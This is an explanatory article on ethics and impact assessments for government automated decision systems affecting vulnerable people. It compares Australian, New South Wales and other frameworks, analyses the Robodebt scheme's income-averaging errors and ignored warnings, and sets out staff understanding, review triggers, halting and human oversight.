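# Ethics assessment of automated government decisions about vulnerable people: staff understanding, review triggers, halting and human oversight

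## What is an ethics assessment of an automated decision system?

Governments use software to decide who receives a pension, how much care at home an older person gets and whether someone must repay a benefit. An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially shapes, an official decision about a person. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past records. An ethics assessment is a documented set of questions that an agency answers before it starts using such a system and again while the system is in use. Governments also publish such assessments as "impact assessments" and "assurance frameworks".

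An ethics assessment requires officials to find out whom a system could hurt, how badly, and who will be accountable for it, while they can still change the design or drop the project. In its *Algorithm impact assessment user guide*, Stats NZ reminds New Zealand's agencies that a completed assessment does not make an algorithm acceptable, and that decision-makers must still take responsibility for deciding whether to use it.

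### From a fixed rule to a recommended budget

The simplest automated decision systems apply a fixed eligibility rule. For example, a program might pay or stop an allowance depending on whether a person's recorded fortnightly income is below a limit. Two people with the same figures always get the same result. But if the recorded income is wrong, or the programmers misread the statute, the program repeats the mistake for everyone affected. Stats NZ warns that very simple algorithms can do as much harm as complex ones. The Australian Information Commissioner's office wants agencies to disclose every type of automation they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning", as IDM reported in *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

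A risk score works differently. A benefit agency's program scores each claimant by how closely their record resembles those of people the agency overpaid in the past, and investigators start with the highest scores. The score determines who has to find three years of payslips, and perhaps whose payments stop during the investigation, but not who is entitled to benefits. Avon and Somerset Constabulary, an English police force, uses predictive profiles in a similar way to guide how officers handle offenders, according to the UK Government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making*. The government calls decisions like these "automated assisted" and those made without human judgement "solely automated", and it wants departments to apply the whole framework to both.

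Other tools recommend a level of funding to an official. In Australian aged care, human assessors record an older person's needs, and the Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory since November 2025, turns the record into a funding classification. The iTnews article *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the assessors could not replace the tool's output with a different decision, so in practice the tool made the decision. Many people who sought a reassessment because their health had worsened ended up with less support. An agency that claims its system "only recommends" should have to show what the official can do with the recommendation.

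Whether software causes harm can also depend on what it is used for. Stats NZ gives the example of a program that converts handwriting to text. It has no material impact on anyone when used in an archive, but when used to process paper application forms, it may disadvantage people whose handwriting it converts poorly.

A Senate inquiry heard that the Australian health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the aged-care tool's decisions. That number cannot show how often the tool erred, because it excludes people who received a wrong decision but didn't request a review. To measure how often a tool errs, an agency needs to estimate the wrong-decision rate, the share of all decisions that are incorrect in law or fact, by re-examining a random sample of decisions.

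### Who is vulnerable, and to what

The people who never ask for a review may well be those with the most to lose. A vulnerable person is someone who, because of their condition or circumstances, would be harmed more by an error or is less able to notice and contest it. The main risk to vulnerable people is an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces, suspends or recovers support, or imposes a penalty.

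People can be vulnerable because of a condition, such as dementia, severe depression or an intellectual disability, or because of their situation. For example, losing a week's money can mean eviction for someone without savings. Between 2016 and 2019, Revenue NSW, a state revenue agency in Australia, unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts. In some cases the system emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*.

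The rest of people's vulnerability comes from the agency's own process. Online-only contact shuts out people without a phone or an internet connection. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a social-security chatbot that may treat people unfairly because vulnerable groups have more trouble accessing it. Someone in hospital can miss a fourteen-day deadline. Australia's Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof by asking people to disprove debts that a computer had calculated from averaged income. When an agency does this, even someone healthy and solvent is vulnerable if they have thrown away old payslips. This kind of vulnerability is probably the easiest to reduce, because an agency can lengthen a deadline or open a telephone line but cannot cure a claimant's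 depression.

Assessments have tended to consider groups rather than individual circumstances. The question on minorities in the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* gives five examples: people with a disability, LGBTIQ+ people, people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and children and young people. The examples don't mention poverty or crisis. A 50-year-old man whose wife has just died, who is two months behind on the rent and has stopped opening his post, fits none of them. The wording ("may include") allows assessors to add him, but a longer list would not solve the problem, because people move in and out of crisis and agency databases rarely record bereavement. A list also includes people who belong to a listed group but cope well.

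A privacy table in the same framework shows how a proxy can mislead. Assessors rate the risk of using sensitive data by the size of the smallest identifiable group, from "very high" for fewer than five people to "very low" for more than fifty. Group size is a sensible measure of the risk that someone will recognise an individual in the data, but it does not measure how badly a wrong decision would hurt the thousands of people in a larger group.

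Starting from the decision works better for identifying who is vulnerable. For each adverse decision, the agency can ask how long a person with no savings could survive it, and what that person would need to reverse it, such as a fixed address, documents, English, the ability to think clearly or a free afternoon. Anyone who lacks one of these needs is vulnerable to that process, even if they aren't on any list of vulnerable people.

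### How an assessment works: New South Wales, 2022

The Australian state of New South Wales announced the framework weeks after its Ombudsman exposed the Revenue NSW case, and required its agencies to use it from March 2022. The framework has since been replaced, but it shows how an assessment works more openly than its successors do.

An agency might want software to re-examine every disability pension once a year and cancel those that no longer qualify, with no official involved. Four responsible officers complete the system's ethics assessment or confirm its result. These named officials answer for the system's use, outcomes, technical performance and data, and no one person may hold all four roles.

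They place the system on a five-step risk scale, which turns mainly on what the software does with its output:

| Rating | Examples that the NSW Government gave |
|---|---|
| Very low | Reports on historical, non-sensitive data |
| Low | Alarm systems, automated doors |
| Midrange | Public chatbots, red-light cameras, analysis of data about vulnerable individuals |
| High | Loan systems that decide within a set range and refer exceptions to a person |
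| Very high | "Autonomous benefits eligibility reviews", self-driving cars, recommendations on prison sentences |

The pension project falls in the bottom row because it would carry out, without any human input, decisions that can damage a person's wellbeing. Read strictly, the framework rules the project out before it is rated, because it opens with a commitment that AI will not make unilateral decisions affecting citizens or their human rights. Yet the scale includes such systems, and a "very high" rating imposes conditions but does not ban the system.

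The officers then work through 25 questions, grouped under community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, accountability and procurement. A satisfactory answer lets them record their reasons and move on. Other answers stop them, for a while or for good:

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team consider systems without AI? | No | Do not proceed |
| Could the system cause significant or irreversible harm, even after planned safeguards? | Yes | Do not proceed without clear legal advice; then seek an ethics committee's approval |
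| The same | Yes, but it improves on existing systems | Obtain legal advice and an ethics committee's approval |
| The same | Unclear | Pause and prepare a benefits plan |
| Do the data reflect the affected population? | No or unclear | Pause and close the gaps |
| Can people appeal easily and cheaply? | No | Pause and set up an appeals process |
| Can someone intervene when a decision raises concern? | No | Pause and set up a process |

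One of these consequences is odd, because an agency that cannot tell whether its system might do irreversible harm must write a plan about benefits. The general instructions are even looser. If the project goes ahead, officers should treat a question they cannot answer as a midrange risk and start with a pilot. The NSW Government cautions that a pilot can do real harm if it involves real decisions.

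Reversible and irreversible harms are also harder to tell apart than they seem. The framework's example of an irreversible harm is a wrongful pension denial that nobody can overturn, which suggests that a right of appeal makes the harm reversible. An appeal that succeeds after eight months restores the pension, but the person may have lost their flat in the meantime. Officers could record that loss under a separate question on secondary and cumulative harms, if they think of it.

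At the end they note the highest risk under each principle and count the risks rated midrange or above. The project then continues unchanged, continues with extra safeguards, or stops. For the pension reviews, the agency would need project-specific legal advice, a pilot and a formal review after the pilot. If midrange or higher risks remained after safeguards, it would also have to submit its self-assessment, in which it had supplied every rating, to an outside review body. The agency would not have to follow that body's recommendations.

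### What the redesign changed

By early 2026 the state had replaced this model with a redesigned AI Assessment Framework. Daniel Ward of its Office for AI, in an interview with the NSW Government, said the old assessment took more than 40 hours and relied on agencies to judge their own risk. The initial assessment now has 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes. Built-in scoring converts the answers to a low, medium or high risk rating, and a longer toolkit opens only for higher-risk uses.

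The redesign also changed what counts as risk. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped with the redesign and explains it in *Building trust in government AI*. Intrinsic risk comes with the task, whoever or whatever performs it, and has three dimensions: the purpose and domain, the irreversibility of harm, and the affected population and its vulnerability. Design risk comes from choices such as how much autonomy the software has or whether people can get a decision corrected. Better design can lower design risk but cannot remove intrinsic risk, so cancelling a benefit carries intrinsic risk even when the engineering is excellent.

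Risk ratings have also changed. In 2022, a public chatbot was an example of midrange risk. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a chatbot that helps people apply for government services is now rated high risk, which triggers privacy, security, legal and accessibility checks and independent review.

CSIRO reports that it tested the scoring logic on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases, and that the logic consistently identified the high-risk ones. This is reasonable evidence that the scoring sorts cases as its designers intended, but it doesn't show whether a hurried official would answer the 16 questions accurately. Systems already in use may also go without the new scoring for some time. In *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, iTnews said it understood that agencies need not reassess these systems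 unless their scope, risk or features have changed greatly.

### The Australian federal tool of December 2025

Federal agencies use a separate instrument, which the Digital Transformation Agency piloted with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024 (*About the AI impact assessment tool*). It has twelve sections. The first four form a threshold assessment, which covers basic facts, purpose and alternatives, a risk rating, and a decision on whether to proceed to a full assessment. The next seven make up most of the full assessment and cover fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, transparency, contestability, human-centred values and accountability. The last covers legal checks, remaining risk and next steps.

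An assessing officer rates eight risks by likelihood and consequence. The highest single rating becomes the overall rating, so low ratings for other risks cannot bring it down. If people disagree on a rating, the officer uses the higher one. The officer rates inherent risk, which is the risk before any new safeguards. In the *Threshold assessment* for the 2024 pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency instead told officers to take planned safeguards into account, so a team could lower its rating by promising to add safeguards later.

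If all eight risks are low, a second official may agree to end the assessment there. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency must complete the full assessment, shrink the project until the risks are low, or abandon it. For a high rating, the policy set out in *AI use case impact assessment* also requires a board or senior executive to govern the system and receive a review of it at least every 12 months. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to apply the policy to existing systems they have not yet assessed.

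The table of consequences fits vulnerable people less well. One of its eight rows covers harm to individuals, businesses and ecosystems together, and the levels rise with both the number of people affected and how badly they are harmed. "Minor" harm means isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, while "severe" means profound harm across broad segments of it. No level clearly describes a wrong cancellation that leaves one sick person homeless, because the harm is isolated but serious. The Digital Transformation Agency calls its examples illustrative, so a careful officer could still rate such a case as severe, but a less careful one could easily rate it lower.

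### Other instruments, and four requirements

New Zealand's algorithm impact assessment also begins with a short screening. An agency that answers "yes" or "unsure" to any question goes on to complete a full questionnaire and report, though agencies may adapt the process to their needs. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments score a system on a questionnaire and must meet stricter requirements the higher its impact level. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum risk-management practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. Several of these instruments cover only AI, so they may not apply to the fixed eligibility rule.

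To protect vulnerable people, an assessment has to settle four matters in more detail than a yes-or-no question allows.

1. **Staff understanding.** The people who use the system or answer for it must know enough to recognise a wrong result and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
2. **Review triggers.** The agency must fix in advance the events or thresholds that oblige it to act. Some call for a case review, in which a person examines one individual's decision afresh. Others call for a system review, which establishes whether the whole system is lawful, accurate and safe to keep using.
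3. **Halting.** The agency must decide when significant distress, meaning psychological or material suffering serious enough to threaten a person's safety, health or ability to meet basic needs, requires a halt. In a halt the harmful action stops for one person, a group or everyone, while support continues by another route.
4. **Human oversight.** People who can understand, question, change and stop what the system does must monitor it, under rules that guard against harmful intervention: human action on a case or a system that leaves affected people worse off without justification.

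## What did Robodebt do, and which warnings went unheeded?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to recover social security payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, designed and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

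### From tax record to debt collector

A law blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces much of the inquiry's overview, which describes the process in detail:

1. DHS obtained from the tax office the wages that employers had reported for each recipient. A program compared them with the earnings that the recipient had declared fortnight by fortnight.
2. If the figures differed, DHS sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy.
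3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given.
4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the program recorded an overpayment. DHS then demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty.
5. DHS deducted the debt from current benefits or required former recipients to arrange repayments. It could send debt collectors after those who did not respond, and take their tax refunds.

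Many people logged on, saw that the employer's name and the total it had reported for the year were correct, and confirmed both. Nobody warned them that DHS would then average the total and might raise a debt.

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only prompted an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to provide more detail. Robodebt removed all three checks in most cases and left the recipient to disprove the debt. By late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notifications a week.

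Recipients often could not prove what they had earned. DHS asked for evidence of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Staff who had studied "behavioural insights" left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

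### Why averaging produced false debts

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in a financial year by working for 10 fortnights at A$1,300 each. She has no work in the other 16 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports zero income. Her employer tells the tax office only that she worked for the firm during that financial year, so the program divides A$13,000 by 26:

| | Each of the 10 working fortnights | Each of the 16 other fortnights | Whole year |
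|---|---|---|---|
| Income she earned and reported | A$1,300 | A$0 | A$13,000 |
| Income the program assigned | A$500 | A$500 | A$13,000 |
| Income she appears to have hidden | None | A$500 | A$8,000 |

Every fortnightly figure is wrong, even though together they add up to the correct total for the year. If, for example, a benefit lets people earn A$150 a fortnight and then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar, an income of A$500 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$175. Over 16 fortnights, the program would calculate an overpayment of A$2,800, and the penalty would raise the claimed debt to A$3,080, although she owes nothing.

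Averaging works only if someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period the employer reports. If this employer had listed the exact 10 fortnights, the program would have assigned A$1,300 to each and found no discrepancy. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes.

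Averaging was also a legal error. The Social Security Act based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help in the weeks when they needed it. Averaging assigned income that a person earned in some weeks to weeks when they had none.

### The scale of the harm

Carney, citing the Royal Commission's report, says Robodebt raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so the number of debts does not show how many people owed nothing. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Carney describes the A$1.751 billion as the amount "repaid or written off", which would include the refunds. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

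The Royal Commission described the scheme's effects as "extensive, devastating, and continuing" (quoted in the BBC's *Robodebt*). According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the inquiry noted that people took out loans, used credit cards and drew down their retirement savings to pay the debts. It also heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. One was Rhys Cauzzo's mother, whose son died in January 2017, about ten weeks after a debt collection company began pursuing him for A$17,000. The inquiry found that debt collectors had sent him six letters, called him 13 times and texted him (The New Daily, 2023). The government later reduced his debt to zero.

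The Royal Commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", but it did not say how many deaths there were. Social media users have claimed that Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths, but McCutchan's fact check, *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, found no evidence for this.

Holmes found that those in charge had paid "little to no regard" to the vulnerable groups the scheme would affect, The Canberra Times reported. DHS consulted no outside welfare organisation about how the scheme might affect people, and many recipients lacked both the means and the ability to use an online system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that DHS, now called Services Australia, document which groups it intends to exclude from a compliance programme. It also recommended that staff speak to a recipient before removing a vulnerability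 flag from their file, and that no flag expire automatically.

Frontline staff could do little to make the process easier for people. Managers told compliance officers to direct callers back to the website, which the officers struggled to use. When inquiries rose, DHS hired short-term workers who lacked expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff, more social workers and more face-to-face help.

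### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The departments or their ministers received warning signs every year from 2014 to 2019. Most of the signs listed below come from the Royal Commission's overview. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes warnings from staff. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt*, recalls the complaints he raised as a member of parliament. The last column applies the four requirements for an ethics assessment, none of which bound officials at the time.

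| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did | Requirement that would have obliged them to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers were concerned that averaging might conflict with the law | DSS, which alerted DHS | Told ministers that the law would have to change, but left this out of the Cabinet proposal | Review triggers: adverse legal advice |
| 2014 onwards | An assistant director objected to the lack of testing; other staff also raised concerns | DHS | Went ahead; some staff felt silenced and left the public service | Staff understanding and human oversight |
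| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact | DHS | Launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots | Review triggers: a minimum response rate |
| 2016 | Distressed constituents complained to Wilkie; in December the Australian Council of Social Service wrote about wrong debts | Ministers; Wilkie also went to the Ombudsman | Ministers defended the scheme; the Ombudsman opened an inquiry | Review triggers: a pattern of complaints |
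| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide | Ministers and both departments | Attacked critics; DHS paused the online system to improve it | Halting |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was lawful | Both departments | DSS withheld the 2014 advice at first, then explained it away | Review triggers: an outside inquiry |
| 2017 onwards | Tribunal members set aside debts that rested on averaging | DHS | Corrected those debts and continued averaging | Review triggers: a successful appeal |
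| During the scheme | People died by suicide after receiving debt notices | Both departments | May have reviewed the individual cases, but did not stop the scheme | Halting, followed by a system review |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | DSS | Left the advice in draft | Halting |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for the debt in a Federal Court case | DHS | Sought to end the case by recalculating the debt; asked for the Solicitor-General's advice | Halting |
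| September to November 2019 | The Solicitor-General rejected averaging, and a second Federal Court case approached settlement | The government | Stopped raising debts on averages alone | Halting, which finally happened |

Officials dropped the first warning from the papers within weeks. In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and the Minister for Social Services agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they claimed that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer relied on averaging.

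Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), records that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but there was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

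The Ombudsman's inquiry was the best chance to stop the scheme early. DSS first gave his office a new in-house opinion that DHS could average income "as a last resort", which cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme to let people correct their income data, though the original plan had also allowed this. The Ombudsman decided not to question the legality of averaging, and in April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

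DHS had by then shown that it could halt the system. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused the online process in January 2017 to fix problems that recipients were having with it, and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. DHS did not change the underlying calculation.

DHS conducted 220,439 reviews before 2017 and another 928,751 under later versions of the scheme, according to footnotes in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About four in five reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Royal Commission's view, become apparent. The last version began in October 2018, two months after the law firm's draft advice, and accounted for 247,459 of the later reviews.

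Tribunal decisions should have been another warning. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could re-decide benefit cases, and several members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. DHS disagreed, but it did not refer those early decisions to DSS for a possible appeal, although the departments' own arrangements required it to. An appeal could have led to a ruling from the tribunal's higher tier. By correcting only the debts of people who appealed, DHS could continue averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The book chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts, or about 400 if that share applies to all 794,000.

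Officials treated the deaths in a similar way. The Royal Commission accepted that each death may have led to an internal review of that person's case, but found that the deaths "did not galvanise" the departments, as quoted in the National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*. Officials reviewing a single case can confirm that everyone followed the procedure and still not check whether the procedure was safe.

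### Would an ethics assessment have stopped the scheme?

The departments would have learned nothing new about income averaging from an ethics assessment. DSS's lawyers had identified the problem while the scheme was still an idea. The Cabinet proposal also had to address whether the plan needed new legislation, a question any good assessment would include, and officials gave a false answer. The wider budget package was projected to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt. With that much money at stake, the same officials would probably have given the same answer in an ethics assessment.

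To solve this, an assessment would have had to ask for every legal opinion on the scheme, including the unfavourable ones. The 2022 New South Wales framework required legal advice for potentially harmful systems, but DSS could have met such a requirement by attaching to the form an opinion in favour of averaging, which it had by early 2017.

That requirement could have made a difference, because some of the people who needed to see the 2014 advice were outside the departments. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and the Ombudsman received the advice late and with a false explanation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that, in future budget proposals, departments state whether a plan needs a change in the law, attach any legal advice on that question and disclose whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice.

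An assessment would also have raised questions that officials had apparently never considered. The letters demanded information, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone had checked which legal power allowed DHS to demand it. Nor had anyone considered the grounds for the 10 per cent penalty, which required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. Asking about people who had moved house or could not use a computer might have exposed the flaws in the letter and website well before the launch.

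Measuring the rate of wrong decisions would have been harder to evade than giving a written answer. DHS could have estimated that rate before sending 20,000 letters a week by checking a random sample of debts from the 2015 pilots against payslips. It already knew that most people in the pilots had not made contact. But officials who ignored adverse legal advice could have ignored a high error rate too, unless someone outside the two departments received the figure and had the power to stop the launch.

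An assessment limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt. The central calculation was simple division, and Carney thinks it a stretch even to call the scheme automated decision-making, because DHS had mostly just taken humans out of an existing process.

Holmes doubted that new procedures would be enough. She wrote that whether the public service could prevent another Robodebt would depend on "the will of the government of the day". Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The courts stopped the real scheme on a point of law, and they would have had little to rule on if it had been lawful. Carney doubts that, under the safeguards that existed at the time, such a scheme would have ended without a change of government.

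## What must staff understand?

Under Robodebt, the lawyers who understood the legal problem never spoke to recipients, and the compliance officers who spoke to them could do little about what they heard. An ethics assessment that says only that "staff will receive training" would not fix this. The assessment should record what each staff member must know and what they can do with that knowledge.

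### Who needs to know what

The table proposes a division of knowledge, based partly on what each group would have needed to know to stop Robodebt.

| Group | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | Where the person's data came from, the system's common errors, signs of distress | Explain the decision, correct the data, get harmful action paused the same day |
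| Case reviewers | What the law requires the agency to prove, how often the output is wrong, what the file leaves out | Decide afresh from the evidence and replace the output |
| Responsible officers | The wrong-decision rate, patterns in complaints and appeals, the system's limits | Order a system review and stop the system |
| Executives | Adverse legal advice, unresolved risks, the cost of checking cases properly | Refuse a risk, or accept it in writing; pay for enough reviewers |
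| Lawyers | How the software calculates, from the rules themselves and not from a project summary | Trace each rule to the Act and get unwelcome advice to the people deciding |

Frontline staff need to know which fact a decision depends on, but they don't need a lawyer's knowledge of the statute. A compliance officer who knew that, under the law, entitlement depended on income in each fortnight could have seen that an annual total did not prove a debt.

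The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) is a guide for Australian federal agencies that covers both fixed rules and machine learning. For lawyers, it recommends labelling every rule in the software with the section of the Act it comes from. Anyone can then compare the two and spot rules that have no section beside them. Lawyers should also look for words in the Act such as "may" or "fit and proper person", which usually mean that someone must exercise judgement. Where the final judgement belongs to an official, the Ombudsman wants the system to state this expressly to that official.

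Data can mislead staff even when the rule is right. Pre-filled fields can bring old or unchecked information into a decision without an officer noticing, and a program can calculate new facts about a person, such as Robodebt's averaged income, without showing how reliable they are. Staff should be able to tell whether the claimant reported each figure on the screen, another organisation supplied it or the program calculated it. The Ombudsman also recommends that staff who help the public be able to see the same system as the person they are helping.

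Staff must also know what an output leaves out. A fraud score does not show intent, and a mismatch between two records does not show which record is wrong. The claimant's file also usually omits events such as a month in hospital.

Frontline staff will often be the first to hear that someone is in danger. They have to recognise a mention of suicide, an eviction notice or a lack of money for food as a reason to act at once, whether or not the database marks the person as vulnerable. They don't have to diagnose anyone to do this. They should also know that a person who has stopped replying may be too unwell to reply.

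To act at once, staff need to know whom to call and on what number. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that federal agencies record who can start or stop the system in normal conditions and who can stop it immediately to prevent harm. It also suggests spreading these roles among several officers where feasible. In its 2022 framework, the NSW Government listed responsible officers' poor awareness of a system's limits as a risk in itself. It told agencies to pause a project until the people in charge knew their responsibilities and could carry them out.

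### The five operator abilities

Section 6.8 of the federal guidance lists five abilities that an agency "may expect" of people who operate an AI system, each of which is harder to achieve in a benefits office than it sounds.

1. **Understanding the system's limitations.** General lessons about AI won't do here. An officer needs to know, for example, that this program handles irregular earnings badly.
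2. **Monitoring the system for anomalies, errors and unexpected performance.** An officer who sees thirty files a day may take a systematic fault for a run of odd cases. To notice the pattern, officers need to see colleagues' corrections and the results of appeals.
3. **Knowing that people tend to over-rely on AI outputs.** This is the easiest ability to teach and probably the least useful alone, since an officer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong figure at four in the afternoon.
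4. **Interpreting outputs correctly, given the system's characteristics.** An officer who reads a fraud flag as a finding of fraud fails this test.
5. **Deciding when to disregard, override or reverse an output.** An override replaces the system's output with a person's own decision. Australia's aged-care assessors could not override their funding tool, and no course could have given them the power.

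The Digital Transformation Agency also tells agencies to consider giving operators refresher training, tests or certificates, and help when they run into problems. It suggests design features that don't rely on staff remembering their training, such as offering several options instead of one answer, or alerting users who have accepted a risky decision.

The NSW Government was firmer in 2022, calling the operators' skill and training "the most important elements" of accountability and saying that training must include the ability to critically query what the system produces. In the averaging example, an officer with the woman's file should ask where the program's figure of A$500 a fortnight came from, and whether anything shows that she worked in the fortnights for which she reported no income. The answers would show that the debt is false, but the officer can find them only if the software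 displays the employer's original record.

### What a fraud flag means

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 have committed fraud. It flags 90 per cent of those 200 and 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Did not commit fraud | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

An officer who opens a flagged file should put the chance of fraud at 15.5 per cent, because only 180 of the 1,160 flagged people have committed fraud. A supplier could still truthfully call the tool 90 per cent accurate, because it sorts 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly. Most flags are wrong because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even the small share of honest claimants who are flagged outnumbers the fraudulent ones.

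The flag raises the probability that a claimant has committed fraud from 2 per cent to 15.5 per cent. That is a fair reason to read the file or telephone the claimant, but a poor reason to stop a payment. If the agency suspended everyone the tool flagged, it would cut off 180 people who had committed fraud and 980 who had not.

Staff should also understand that the share of correct flags depends on how common fraud is and how often the tool flags innocent people. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants had committed fraud, the same tool would raise 1,800 correct flags and 800 false ones, so 69 per cent would be correct. An agency that tries a tool on its most suspicious files and then applies it to everyone should therefore expect a larger share of flags to be false. With the original 200 fraudulent claimants and a false-flag rate of 1 per cent instead of 10, the tool would wrongly flag 98 people,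 and about 65 per cent of its flags would be correct.

A real agency never knows the figure of 200, only which cases its investigators confirmed, and it may never find the 20 people the tool missed. If it also counts every unchallenged debt as a correct flag, the tool will look more accurate than it is, because the count will include people who were wrongly flagged but could not find their old payslips to prove it.

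If the tool ran every year and its mistakes fell at random, an honest claimant would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false flag in five years. If its mistakes are linked to something such as irregular hours, the tool may flag many of the same people each time, so a case reviewer should not treat an earlier flag on a file as independent evidence.

A high rate of false flags can also lead staff to ignore the tool. The NSW Government listed this risk alongside over-reliance in 2022. An officer who closes five or six wrongly flagged files for every real fraud may start closing all flagged files without reading them.

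This calculation is easier with counts of people than with percentages, but most people still get it wrong. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined the results of 35 articles on problems of this type. About 4 per cent of people found the right answer when the problem gave percentages, and about 24 per cent did when it gave counts. The agency should therefore do the arithmetic itself and print "about 15 in every 100 flags are correct" beside the flag.

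### What the rules require

The European Union weakened its general training duty in July 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that develop or use AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures "to support the development of" AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both versions of the article.

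According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission proposed to drop this direct obligation, and in March 2026 the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in the form of "support". The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises. That concern is reasonable for a small business, but the same wording now applies to a national benefits agency. The text keeps one useful requirement, that organisations planning these measures consider the people on whom they will use the system.

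Benefits agencies will face a stricter rule in Article 26(2), which the 2026 amendment did not change. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, an agency that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The authority requirement matters most, because an agency could train the aged-care assessors perfectly and still break the rule if it didn't give them the necessary authority.

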